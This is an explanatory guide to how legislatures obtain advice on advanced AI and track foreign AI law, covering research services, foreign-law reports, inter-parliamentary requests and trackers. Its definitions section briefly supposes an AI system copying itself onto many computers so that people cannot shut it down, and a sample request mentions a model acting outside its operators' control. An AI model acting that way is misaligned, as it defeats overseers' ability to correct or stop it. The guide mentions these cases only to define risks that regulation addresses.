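# How legislators get expert advice on advanced AI and keep track of AI regulation abroad

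## What legislators need to know about advanced AI and who advises them

Legislatures take advice on AI because most of their members have neither built AI systems nor read other countries' AI laws. They get this advice from their own researchers, the staff of other parliaments, committee witnesses, offices that study technology for legislators, and outsiders such as academics, campaign groups and companies. It covers what foreign laws require, what the technology can do now, and what it may do over the coming years.

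A legislator might have to vote in two weeks on an amendment to an AI bill. The amendment would require companies that build the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities before release and give a regulator the results. The legislator has two to five staff, who also answer constituents, manage the schedule and follow every other bill. A company has written to the office that no other country imposes such a requirement. A campaign group has written that several do, and that without the requirement people could lose control of AI within a few years. One staff member has perhaps two or three days to find out who is right.

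### Two kinds of question

Somebody can check whether other countries impose the duty by looking up the text of the law, seeing whom it covers and noting the date. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, keeps a public list of what its members and others have done, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). According to the May 2026 update, Cyprus had adopted a law on AI-generated deepfakes in March 2026. The update also reported that Brazil's Senate had approved a comprehensive AI bill in December 2024 but the Chamber of Deputies was still considering it, so an adviser who told the member in May 2026 that Brazil had a comprehensive AI law would have been wrong.

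Common mistakes are to treat a bill as a law, or to treat guidance or a voluntary promise as a binding instrument, meaning a law, regulation or order with legal effect. People also confuse the date a law enters into force, when it legally exists, with the date a duty in it becomes applicable, when people must start obeying it. The second date may come years later. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its duties were due to apply only later.

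No official text settles whether people could lose control of AI within a few years, and informed people disagree. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports that some observers think a transformative age of AI has already begun, some think it will begin only with much more capable systems, and some think much of the talk is hype. An adviser can usefully tell the member who believes what, on what evidence, and what would change their minds. But an adviser who presents a forecast as a fact that staff could look up misleads the member, even if the forecast later comes true.

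Questions about AI technology and questions about foreign law overlap. When the European Commission first proposed the AI Act, it listed the techniques that the law would cover. Bar-Siman-Tov recounts that the proposal did not mention generative AI, which produces text and images, because EU policymakers did not yet have it in view. By the end of the legislative process, generative AI had become the main subject of public discussion about AI, and the European Parliament had rejected the idea of a list. A foreign legislature that copied the first draft would have had an accurate account of the proposal, but it would also have copied a bad guess about the technology.

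### Three terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is hard to write into law because a statute needs a fixed test of which models it covers, and any fixed test becomes outdated as models improve.

*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A program is not superintelligent just because it beats every human at chess, or even at mathematics.

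*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a person wants, such as committing fraud or carrying out a cyberattack, and from an ordinary fault that an operator can end by switching the system off. The definition does not require superintelligence, because a less capable system that had copied itself onto many computers might also be hard to stop. Advisers disagree about how likely loss of control is, but the subject has reached parliaments. One Inter-Parliamentary Union event is titled *Extreme risks from AI: the parliamentary role in setting limits*.

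### How many parliaments are asking

In June 2025 the Inter-Parliamentary Union counted 37 countries whose parliaments had taken some action on AI policy. The count reached 50 in August, according to Bar-Siman-Tov, and the Union reported 57 in December 2025 and 68 in its update of 25 May 2026. That is a little over a third of the world's 189 national parliaments.

It takes little parliamentary activity to get onto the Union's list. Burkina Faso's entry rests largely on a parliamentary question to a minister and a bill that the government had yet to submit. Part of the rise must also come from the Union adding earlier activity, because it began compiling the list only in February 2025, depends on parliaments for its information and includes a good deal that happened in 2024. Enacted laws are a stricter measure. Bar-Siman-Tov reports from Stanford University's *AI Index* that 39 of 114 countries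 surveyed passed at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2024. Together they passed 204, including 40 in 2024. According to the same source, 1,889 legislative proceedings across 75 countries and territories mentioned AI in 2024, more than nine times as many as in 2016.

Research staff have to explain a bill whether or not it passes, so the number of bills matters more to them than the number of laws. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed very few. US states enacted 131 AI-related laws that year, up from one in 2016.

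### Why a legislature starts behind

Government ministries draft bills and agencies buy and run AI systems, so a legislature mostly learns about both by asking. In Argentina, members of Congress have proposed a resolution that would ask the Ministry of Security to explain the structure, functions and main tools of its new AI unit, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. In Australia, a parliamentary committee that audits public spending opened an inquiry into how government bodies use AI. Its February 2025 report found that departments were adopting AI inconsistently and were not open enough about decisions that involve algorithms.

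The companies have a different advantage because they built the models, ran the tests, and decide what to publish. They also pay a great many people to talk to legislators.

The best figures on expert advice for legislators come from the United States. Congress is among the best-staffed legislatures in the world, so the gap between what legislators need to know and the advice available to them is probably wider in most other countries. The Congressional Research Service has a permanent, non-partisan staff who answer members' questions and write briefings. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026) gives the service 641 funded posts, of which it used 591 in fiscal 2025, and a budget of about $136.1 million. That is a little over one post for each of the 535 voting members, to cover everything from farm subsidies to missile defence. The service is part of the Library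 of Congress. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026), the Library's acting head, told a House subcommittee that the Library had shrunk from more than 5,000 staff in the early 1990s to about 3,100, and that its funding had stayed level since fiscal 2024 while pay and prices rose.

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The companies were Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was about a quarter of all federal lobbyists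 and 168% more than three years before. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including nearly $2 million in the second quarter, according to federal disclosures reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

These figures are not directly comparable. Lobbyists also work on the White House and the departments, the six companies have interests well beyond AI, and Public Citizen counts anyone whose filings mention AI even once in a year. All three make the gap look bigger than it is. The research service's $136.1 million, though, pays for work on every subject Congress deals with, and only a small part of it can go to AI. Congress also gets help from other bodies, including the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office. But according to the Congressional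 Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the whole legislative branch, including its police force and buildings, gets about 0.4% of discretionary federal spending authority, a share that has hardly changed since 1976.

A committee of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026) acknowledged in April 2026 that many parliaments struggle to keep up with AI, and it urged them to share what they learn.

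### The channels of advice

A member or a committee can get advice in five main ways. The speeds below are rough, and parliaments differ.

| Channel | Who asks | Who answers | How fast | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research service | A member, a member's staff or a committee | The legislature's own researchers | Hours for a fact, days or weeks for a memo | General briefings often are; replies to one member usually are not |
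| Other parliaments | The research service, for a member or committee | Research staff in other parliaments | Weeks | Usually not in full |
| Committee inquiry | A committee | Witnesses, in writing and in person | Months | Yes, apart from confidential evidence |
| Technology assessment office | A committee or the office's governing board | The office's analysts, with outside experts | Months, sometimes over a year | Usually |
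| Outside adviser | A member or a committee | An academic, campaign group, company or visiting specialist | A day to a few weeks | Usually not, unless the adviser submits it as evidence |

A *comparative request* is a question that a parliament's research staff send to the staff of many other parliaments at once to learn how other countries handle a problem. A *committee inquiry* is an investigation in which a group of legislators takes evidence and publishes a report. *Technology assessment* is the study, for a legislature, of a technology's likely effects and the available policy options. Some parliaments have a permanent office for this work, while others commission it from outside. Austria's parliament commissioned a monitoring report on AI from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences and received it in November 2024, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

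Most of the options in the table are too slow for a member with two weeks before a vote. The Australian Senate set up a select committee on AI in March 2024, which held six public hearings and reported that November, eight months later. The member can't start an inquiry like that in time, but can still read its report, as well as the study of AI regulation, with foreign case studies, that the research staff of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies published in 2024. It therefore makes sense to ask the research service what already exists before asking for something new. A committee clerk who expects a fight over frontier models next year has to commission the slower work now, before any member has asked for it.

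### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Speed and publicity are poor guides to the quality of advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a study by Cash, Clark and colleagues of how science reaches decision-makers, provides the standard tests. Advice is *credible* if it is technically sound, *salient* if it bears on the decision at hand and arrives before the decision is made, and *legitimate* if the adviser produced it fairly, with proper regard for people who have other interests and views.

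A paper can meet some standards and fail others. A long academic review of AI safety testing may be sound but no help with the wording of clause 14. The company's letter may address clause 14 line by line and get the engineering right, but the company has a financial interest in the clause because it would have to pay for the tests.

The tests often conflict. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman quotes the finding that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others." If the research service sends its draft on the amendment to companies, campaigners and academics for comment, the result will be fairer but may miss the vote. A short note on clause 14 alone will be in time but may have to leave out doubts that a careful engineer would insist on including. If the note also recommends how to vote, members on the losing side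 will have a reason to distrust the next one. Goldman thinks that the US Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, had earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, and that too few members used it.

Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise all three qualities together rather than choose among them, and that this requires deliberately managing the boundary between experts and decision-makers. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on warning the public about eruptions. Their subject was sustainable development, so applying the tests to a parliament's advice on AI is an inference, though a natural one.

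The tests also don't matter equally for the two questions in the member's post. If the company says that no other country has such a duty, the staff can check the claim against the statutes, so the company's interest in the answer matters less. Its lawyers may know foreign AI law better than anyone in the legislature, since the company has to comply with it. Nobody can check a forecast about loss of control that way before the vote, so the member has to rely much more on how the adviser chose the experts, who paid for the work, and whether people who disagree got a hearing.

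## Commissioning a report on foreign AI law

To find out what foreign AI law requires, a legislator's staff can ask a lawyer at their own legislature who reads other countries' statutes to write a *foreign-law report*, which sets out the law of one or more other countries on a question. They can also send the question to the research staff of other parliaments, each of which will reply about its own country. A legislature that employs no such lawyer has to rely on these replies.

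### Asking an in-house specialist

The Law Library of Congress writes reports on foreign law for the US Congress. Like the Congressional Research Service, it is part of the Library of Congress. Members of Congress, their staff, committees, federal courts and executive agencies can all request a report, according to the Law Library's *Legal Reports* page. A member's office can send its question by phone or through a web page that opens only on Capitol Hill.

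A foreign-law specialist then researches the question. Many of the specialists have a law degree from their country of origin and a master's degree from an American law school, according to the Law Library of Congress' *The Most Viewed Legal Research Reports and Global Legal Monitor Articles* (2026). They work from primary sources (the laws themselves, not commentary on them) and use a collection with materials in nearly 140 languages, according to the library's *Law Library Provides Global Legal Research* (2013). When a report covers many countries, each specialist writes the chapters on the countries they cover, and one of them adds a comparative summary.

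The Law Library of Congress offers guidance on the laws of more than 240 jurisdictions, according to its leaflet, but its specialists don't know them all equally well. In 2021 it named 18 primary jurisdictions for its specialists and left the others to foreign-trained lawyers on contract. The 18 included China, Japan and the EU, but not South Korea. In the Law Library's 2019 report on AI, one specialist wrote the chapters on both Japan and South Korea, and another wrote the chapters on ten countries, including Belarus and Slovenia. Those chapters may be sound, but an office planning to base an amendment on one should ask whether the specialist read the statute in the original language or in translation.

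The specialists know legal systems rather than technologies. Kelly Buchanan, then one of the two division chiefs, said in 2013 that a specialist might deal with one country's taxes one day and another's family law the next. A request about AI therefore has to explain its technical terms. A specialist in Japanese law may not know the difference between a frontier model and a chatbot that another company has built on it.

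The Law Library also does not give legal advice. A specialist can report what a foreign statute requires companies to disclose, but won't say whether a particular company has broken it. Members who want policy options can turn to the Congressional Research Service, whose 2025 comparison, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, sets out some for Congress.

*A Holiday Greeting from the Law Librarian of Congress* (Bulut, 2025) reports that the Law Library's foreign-law divisions gave 1,053 in-depth research responses in fiscal 2025, 313 of them to members of Congress. Those 313 responses, on all subjects, come to about three for every five voting members. Two older counts are higher, but the three figures count different things, so they don't show whether the work has shrunk. The Law Library wrote 415 reports for members in 2012, and its staff produced 995 reports, studies and memoranda for congressional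 offices in 2004, according to LLRX's *The Directorate of Legal Research at the Library of Congress*.

A Law Library report becomes public only if the office that asked for it agrees. More than 4,000 are online, but they are a biased sample, because an office that dislikes the answer can keep it private. Staff who find no public report on a question therefore can't conclude that nobody has asked it. The date of a report also matters, because the Law Library describes the law as it stood at the time of writing and doesn't update a report unless it says otherwise.

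### Four reports on AI, and what each one counted

The Law Library has published at least four reports on AI law since 2019. They differ so much in scope that reading the wrong one could give a false picture of a country's AI law.

| Date | Jurisdictions | Length | What the specialists included |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 62 | More than 130 pages | Laws, national strategies, guidelines, ethics codes and official statements |
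| July 2023 | 5 | 92 pages | AI laws and bills, and general laws that apply to AI |
| August 2023 | All those that the research staff cover | 24 pages | Laws and bills that expressly mention AI |
| August 2025 | 22, plus international law | 275 pages | Answers to set questions about AI in armed conflict |

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Selected Jurisdictions* (Gesley, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) includes guidelines and ethics codes because there was so little AI law to report. The most advanced rules it describes were for testing self-driving vehicles. It covers India in about seven pages, and South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe together in one.

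By August 2023 there was enough legislation to apply a stricter test for inclusion. *Regulation of artificial intelligence around the world* (Cantekin, 2023) contains a short comparative summary and two tables, one for jurisdictions and one for international organisations. The jurisdictions table included laws and bills that specifically referred to AI, or to systems that use it, and that had legal effect or would have it once adopted. It left out guidance and policy documents without legal effect, according to The Living Library's extract from the report. International organisations' documents only had to mention AI.

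This rule stops governments from getting credit for non-binding strategies, and a second lawyer who applied it would produce much the same list. It also let a small staff cover the world in 24 pages.

But many of the laws that govern AI don't mention it. A month earlier, *Safety and security of artificial intelligence systems* (Buchanan and Gesley, 2023) covered Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Only the EU and Canada were preparing a dedicated AI law. All five applied general legislation to AI, according to the Law Library of Congress' *New Law Library Report on Safety and Security of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The August table would omit a general data protection law that doesn't mention AI, even if that law were the main constraint on AI companies in the country.

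A list of laws also can't show that a country has no rule, which is sometimes the answer a legislator needs. In 2019 Gesley and colleagues noted that New Zealand, unlike other countries, had no specific legal requirement for a vehicle to have a driver. This matters to anyone asking where a company may test a driverless car, but a search for statutes that mention AI wouldn't find it.

Suppose a company tells a member that no other country makes AI developers report safety incidents. The member's staff check a list compiled under the August 2023 rule, find nothing, and tell the member that the company is right. They could easily be wrong, because a cybersecurity law might require every large digital business to report a serious break-in within days, and that would cover the theft of an AI model even if the law doesn't mention AI. With the 2019 rule, the staff could make the opposite mistake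 and count a voluntary code as a duty. Under either rule, they would first have to separate laws from bills.

The office can fix this by stating in its request what the report should include. For most questions about a proposed duty, it should ask for binding laws that name AI and general laws that also apply. It should have the specialist list bills and guidance separately and label them.

The requester also decides much of what a report covers. The Library of Congress' *Use of Artificial Intelligence During Times of Conflict* (Gesley, Myers and colleagues, 2025), written by a team of 21, covers a common set of topics for 22 jurisdictions. The topics include AI legislation, AI in cyber warfare, social media during conflicts and facial recognition. The last topic is whether a legislature that cannot meet as usual has special procedures that rely on AI. A specialist would probably not have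 added this topic without being asked.

The report was the Law Library's third most viewed of 2025, but it would help little with a bill on frontier models because it was about conflict and its 22 jurisdictions did not include South Korea. The title names only 21 of them, leaving out Serbia, which has its own chapter.

These reports age quickly. In mid-2019 the Law Library was still introducing readers to its 2019 report, which it described as a snapshot of the law in January. In the summer of 2023 it wrote that the EU intended to adopt its AI Act by the end of the year. The EU did not adopt it until 2024, and the Canadian bill covered in the same report never became law. A specialist's report gives the office a reliable starting date, and staff can then use trackers, which are regularly updated public lists of laws and bills, to find later changes.

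### What other research services have published

A legislature without foreign-law specialists can often use research done for another legislature. The European Parliament's research service has published a briefing on the AI Act and revised it several times as the proposal became law. It gives legislatures outside the EU a free account of the Act by people who followed its drafting. Legislatures outside Brazil can also use the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies' 2024 study.

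The weakness of borrowed work is that it was written to answer someone else's question. The European Parliament's staff wrote for members who were deciding what the AI Act should say. A legislator elsewhere may care about one article of the Act and whether a regulator has ever enforced that article.

### Asking other parliaments

When no existing report answers the question, a research service can send a comparative request. Most such requests in Europe go through the European Centre for Parliamentary Research and Documentation (ECPRD), which the speakers of European parliamentary assemblies created in 1977. It is a network of parliamentary staff with no budget of its own, and the European Parliament pays for its secretariat and website. ECPRD's *Activity Report* (2025) counts 63 parliamentary chambers from 52 countries and European institutions in the network. A few parliaments outside Europe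 take part, including those of Canada and Israel.

Each chamber has a *correspondent*, a senior official who handles its requests and replies. If a member in one of these parliaments wanted to know who else makes AI companies report incidents, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The member asks the research service, and a researcher drafts the questions.
2. The correspondent posts the request on ECPRD's private website, chooses which chambers should get it, and sets a deadline.
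3. Correspondents in those chambers pass it to a colleague who knows the subject.
4. The colleagues write their replies and the correspondents post them.
5. The researcher who drafted the questions compares the replies and writes them up for the member.
6. The correspondent posts this write-up, which ECPRD calls a *final summary*, so that other parliaments can use it.

Until recently, correspondents sent nearly all requests as Word or PDF files. ECPRD introduced an online form in 2022 so that staff could compare replies question by question and reuse good questions, but correspondents used it for only 25 of 388 requests in 2023 and about one in six in 2024. ECPRD designed its new website to accept only the form and planned to switch to the site on 4 June 2026, so correspondents have presumably had to use the form since then.

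Before drafting anything, the researcher should search the website for earlier requests. Parliaments asked one another about AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and about their own use of AI for translation, reports and chatbots.

### Too many questions

Members of the network sent 676 requests in 2023 and 2024 and got 19,197 replies, about 28 per request. Chambers answered a little over 72% of the requests they received, so a typical request must have gone to about 39 chambers. The German Bundestag sent the most requests, 67. The parliament of Cyprus sent 46, and the UK House of Commons sent 18.

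Sending one of these requests takes little effort. If each reply takes half a day to write, which is a guess, a request that gets 28 replies takes up about 14 working days in other parliaments. The number of requests rose from 10 in 2000 to a record 388 in 2023. In March 2023, ECPRD's executive committee discussed "the inability of most correspondents to deal effectively with this workload".

The committee set up a working group to rewrite the 2007 guidelines on requests. The committee approved the new version in June 2024, and the correspondents adopted it that November. The aims were to improve the questions, reduce their number and give people longer to answer. For years, ECPRD has also told members to send each request only to the chambers that need to see it.

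Requests fell to 288 in 2024, about the same as in 2015. ECPRD thinks the fall was probably due to its efforts to make members aware of the workload. That may be right, but the correspondents adopted the guidelines only six weeks before the end of the year, and one year's fall after a record high is weak evidence.

Chambers' reply rate rose from 65.6% in 2021 to 72.8% in 2023, even as requests increased. That is to the correspondents' credit, but the rate doesn't measure how thorough their replies were.

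About 71% of replies arrived by the deadline, and 83% had arrived within five days after it. Out of 28 replies, a researcher can therefore expect about 20 on time and about three more in the next five days. It makes sense to set the deadline at least a week before the member needs the answer, especially before a vote.

Correspondents posted a final summary for only 44.5% of requests in 2023 and 37.9% in 2024. Some researchers may have written a summary for their own member without uploading it, but that doesn't help the next parliament with the same question, which has to read all the replies itself or, more likely, ask again. A service can therefore reduce repeat requests from others by posting its own summaries.

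### What staff may do with a reply

A reply comes from a researcher and, according to ECPRD, does not necessarily reflect the official position of the researcher's parliament. A member who relies on a reply to tell the chamber that "the Finnish parliament has confirmed" something has probably misdescribed the reply.

Nobody may pass a reply to anyone outside the network without its authors' permission. Staff therefore need permission from every parliament concerned before they give the replies to a journalist or a campaign group, or attach them to a published committee report. Even members have had trouble with this. In September 2023 the executive committee discussed a request from Israel's parliament, the Knesset, to publish a study based partly on an ECPRD questionnaire. The following year ECPRD was still working out a policy on the use of replies in outside publications.

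The researcher can avoid most of the problem by asking which article of which law imposes the duty. If the reply includes this, staff can check the law and cite it directly. The law is public and is better evidence than the reply.

### A bad request and a good one

The wording of a request matters more here than with an in-house specialist, who can telephone the member's office to ask what it meant. Thirty strangers in thirty parliaments will mostly just guess. Here is an invented request that gives them plenty to guess about:

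> How does your country regulate artificial intelligence? Please include any rules on AI safety and incidents. We would be grateful for a reply by Friday.

If the correspondent sends this to all 63 chambers and they reply at the usual rate, about 45 replies will come back. About 30 will be from EU member states, which have 41 of the chambers, and nearly all of those will describe the same AI Act. Other chambers will attach a national AI strategy, explain how to report a personal data breach, or mention a bill without saying whether it passed. At least one parliament will probably send its rules on staff use of chatbots. Some of the replies will be excellent, but the researcher won't be able to put them in one table. If a reply has nothing on incident reporting, the researcher can't tell whether the country has no such law or the author ran out of time before Friday.

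A better request takes perhaps an hour longer to write:

> Our committee will vote in March on whether companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models must report serious safety incidents to a public authority. Such incidents include the theft of a model, its use in a major cyberattack, or a model acting outside its operators' control. We do not need information on national AI strategies or on parliaments' own use of AI.
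>
> 1. Does any binding national or regional law in your country require these companies to report such incidents? Please include general laws, such as cybersecurity laws, that apply to them without mentioning AI.
> 2. If so, please give the article number, a link to the official text, the date the law entered into force and the date from which companies must report.
> 3. Who must report, to whom and how quickly? What is the penalty for not reporting?
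> 4. Has any company reported an incident under this law, as far as you know?
> 5. If there is no such law, is there a bill, and what stage has it reached? Please list guidance and voluntary commitments separately.
> 6. May we quote your reply in a public document?
>
> A plain "no" is a useful answer. Chambers in EU member states need reply only if their national law adds something to the AI Act. Please date your reply and send it within four weeks.

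The opening paragraph explains what the answer is for, so that a reader who knows of a relevant law the questions don't quite cover can mention it. It also defines the models in plain words, because "frontier model" may not be a legal term in the country that receives the question. Question 1 covers general laws as well, which avoids the gap in the August 2023 rule. It also covers regional law, because federal countries may regulate AI below the national level. For example, California passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and a researcher asked only about US federal law could truthfully leave it out.

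Question 2 separates the date a law enters into force from the date the duty applies, and gives staff what they need to check the answer. Question 4 is the most likely to go unanswered, because regulators may keep reports confidential. It is still worth asking, because the committee can learn little about how such a duty works in practice from one that nobody has yet used.

This request would bring far fewer replies. Outside the EU member states, the researcher could ask 22 chambers and assemblies, including the European Parliament, whose staff can answer for the AI Act. At the usual rate about 16 would reply, but the number might well be lower because some rarely do. Azerbaijan's parliament sent one reply in two years, while Serbia's sent 26. Most of those that replied would probably answer "no", perhaps attaching a cybersecurity law. The researcher could put the replies in a table in an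 afternoon, and the member could then say with some confidence how many of the countries that answered have such a duty.

The member could not say that about the world, because no parliament from China, Japan or South Korea replied to any ECPRD request in 2023 or 2024, and the US Congress sent only 26 replies. These countries' AI laws are among those that matter most, and a committee that relied on the network alone would learn little or nothing about them. A legislature with foreign-law specialists should give them this part of the question, in the same words, so that the answers fit the same table. A legislature without such specialists can write directly to the research services in Tokyo, Seoul and Washington. ECPRD members already exchange many questions privately, outside the network's website and statistics.

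## Monitoring foreign AI law as it changes

In October 2025, an adviser could correctly tell a legislator that the EU's main duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply from 2 August 2026, the date set in the AI Act. On 27 July 2026, six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A legislator who reread the adviser's briefing in August 2026 could not have told from it that the dates had changed.

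A research service can catch most changes like this if it decides in advance which countries to follow, where to look, what to record and when to alert a member. It also needs a list of what it has already told members. Otherwise, staff may read about a change in a newsletter without realizing that it affects a briefing they wrote nine months earlier.

### Setting up the routine

Following six or seven jurisdictions properly is better than following thirty badly. A committee working on frontier models would probably choose the EU, any country whose law its own bill copies, and the United States and China, where companies develop most of these models. It should list California separately because of the state's incident-reporting law. Staff can look up other countries when members mention them in debate.

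For each jurisdiction, staff should note where to find the laws in force and where to find bills and drafts, because these are often in different places.

| Jurisdiction | Laws in force | Bills and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Official Journal and the EUR-Lex database | European Parliament's Legislative Observatory |
| United States | US Code and Federal Register | Congress' public bill database |
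| California | The legislature's public database | The same database |
| United Kingdom | The National Archives' legislation database | Parliament's bill pages |
| China | National People's Congress' law database, regulators' websites | The same websites, which post some drafts for comment |
| South Korea | The government's Korean Law Information Center | National Assembly's bill database |
| Japan | The government's e-Gov law database | Bill lists of the two chambers |

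English translations of Chinese, Korean and Japanese laws can appear months after the originals. If nobody on the staff reads the language, the service should arrange in advance for someone who does, perhaps a law librarian or an academic.

Staff then need to agree which events to log.

| Event | What to record | When to tell members |
|---|---|---|
| New bill | Sponsor, and whether the government supports it | Monthly note |
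| Adoption | Date of the final vote and any steps left | Same day if a similar bill is before the legislature |
| Entry into force | Date and official publication number | Monthly note |
| Date of application | Which duty starts, and for whom | A week ahead |
| Amendment | Old and new wording | At once if a current briefing relies on the old wording |
| Delay | Old date, new date and the duties that did not move | At once, with an earlier warning if a delay looks likely |
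| Court ruling | What the court struck down or suspended, and any appeal | At once if it stops a duty |
| Repeal, or a bill that lapses | Date and any replacement | At once if members are citing the law or bill |

A delay needs its own row because it doesn't change a law's status. The AI Act, for example, was in force before the Omnibus and still is. Lapsed bills are easy to miss because there may be no announcement. In May 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union still reported in its list that a Canadian committee "has been discussing" Bill C-27, which contained a proposed AI law. The bill had died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

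Some laws also need a separate date recorded for when penalties start. South Korea's AI law has been in force since January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A member who says Korean companies now risk a fine would be wrong, even though the law's duties already apply.

Automatic alerts can arrive daily, but a researcher should also open each official source once a month, even if no alert has come in. A weekly check is safer for a foreign law that a pending bill relies on, with a last check on the morning of the vote. The service should keep a calendar of when duties start and when the guidance and standards that companies need first are due, because a missed deadline for guidance or standards can be the earliest sign of a delay. For example, in February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View*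 (2026), a law firm's fortnightly roundup, reported that the EU had missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk AI.

Members need to hear at once if they have relied, or are about to rely, on a statement about foreign law that is no longer true, but few want to hear about every bill in seven jurisdictions. To know when to alert them, staff need a log of every statement about foreign law that they have given to members, with the article number, the date of the last check and the briefings that contain it. When a date in a foreign law changes, staff can search the log for the old date.

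### Seven trackers

Trackers save staff from reading every official gazette, but they differ in what they cover. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists almost anything a parliament does about AI, including seminars. Specialists and librarians at the Law Library of Congress write the *Global Legal Monitor*, an online legal newspaper which published 221 articles in 2025 on all areas of law. Two of its ten most-read articles that year were about AI, and both concerned bills.

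The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has replaced its AI policy database with a Policy Navigator. It holds more than 1,300 initiatives, including strategies and public bodies as well as laws, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Government contact points write some entries and OECD experts write others. Users can see who updated each entry and when (*The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, 2025), which is useful because a government's contact point has some reason to present the country's policies favourably.

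IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, publishes the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*. The tracker has four columns for each country: AI laws and policies, the authorities responsible, other relevant laws, and context. The column for other laws can include laws that govern AI without mentioning it.

AGORA is a dataset of AI laws, regulations and standards that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs with other universities. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues presented it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* as a response to the lack of shared concepts for describing such documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* explains that if a long law has one part about AI, that part gets its own entry. This helps someone looking for an AI clause inside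 a defence budget. AGORA contains more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. In early 2025, when it had a little over 600, the project acknowledged that it "skews toward U.S. law and policy", as quoted in beSpacific's *AI governance documents*.

Staff at Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss project, break each legal change into dated steps, review every entry themselves and link it to the official source. *All country summaries*, from the University of Zurich's AI Policy Observatory, describes each country's approach under the same few headings and is the easiest of the seven for a beginner to read.

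| Tracker | Who runs it and who pays | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | World organisation of parliaments, with members' contributions | 68 countries in May 2026 | Monthly |
| *Global Legal Monitor* | Law Library of Congress, with public money | Worldwide but selective | About four articles a week |
| OECD Policy Navigator | OECD, with governments' contributions | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Entry by entry |
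| IAPP | Professional association, with income from members | 29 jurisdictions in January 2026 | Occasional full updates |
| AGORA | CSET and partner universities, with grants | Strongest on the United States | Roughly monthly |
| Digital Policy Alert | St. Gallen Endowment, a Swiss non-profit | Mainly the G20, EU countries and Switzerland | Daily monitoring |
| AI Policy Observatory | University of Zurich | Selected countries | Irregular, and different for each country |

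All seven are in English. The full IAPP tracker is for members only, so a parliament may have to pay for it. University projects are free but can stop when a grant runs out.

Two trackers may agree because one copied the other. The January 2026 edition of the IAPP's tracker links to Digital Policy Alert as its source for an Argentine bill. The consultancy Oxera built its *AI Policy Map* (2026) mainly from OECD data, then manually added policies missing from the OECD's database. Few trackers follow what happens after a law passes. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a personal website that lists such tools, rates coverage of penalties and compliance as thin.

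### Looking for the Omnibus in each of them

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) gives the clearest account of the delay. It lists six dated steps, from the proposal to entry into force, and includes a note that the law sets fixed dates for high-risk AI.

The OECD's analysts were working on EU entries around the time the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. They added *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry on the body that enforces parts of the AI Act, on 21 July and updated it on 28 July. But the main fields in the OECD's record of the Act itself, *Artificial Intelligence Act (AI ACT)*, include its status, its start year and whether it is binding, and postponing some of the duties changes none of these. A user who filtered for changes in status would have missed the delay.

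The Inter-Parliamentary Union updated its list on 25 May, more than two weeks after EU negotiators had agreed on the Omnibus. Its note on the EU stated only that the Act "came into effect in August 2024", which doesn't distinguish entry into force from application, though the list was meant to record what national parliaments do. AGORA's team released a version on 16 June, before the Council of the EU had adopted the law. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had six new versions between mid-January and mid-June, so a user might reasonably expect a new law to appear within a month or two, if the team selects it. A search for the Omnibus in the *Global Legal Monitor* found nothing, though it may have missed an article.

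The IAPP covered the change in a separate article for members, *Rewriting the rules of AI*. But the web page for its tracker, by Simpson, Denney and colleagues, refers readers to a February 2026 article for the latest comprehensive update. That article came out five months before the Omnibus took effect, though the IAPP may have revised individual tracker entries since then.

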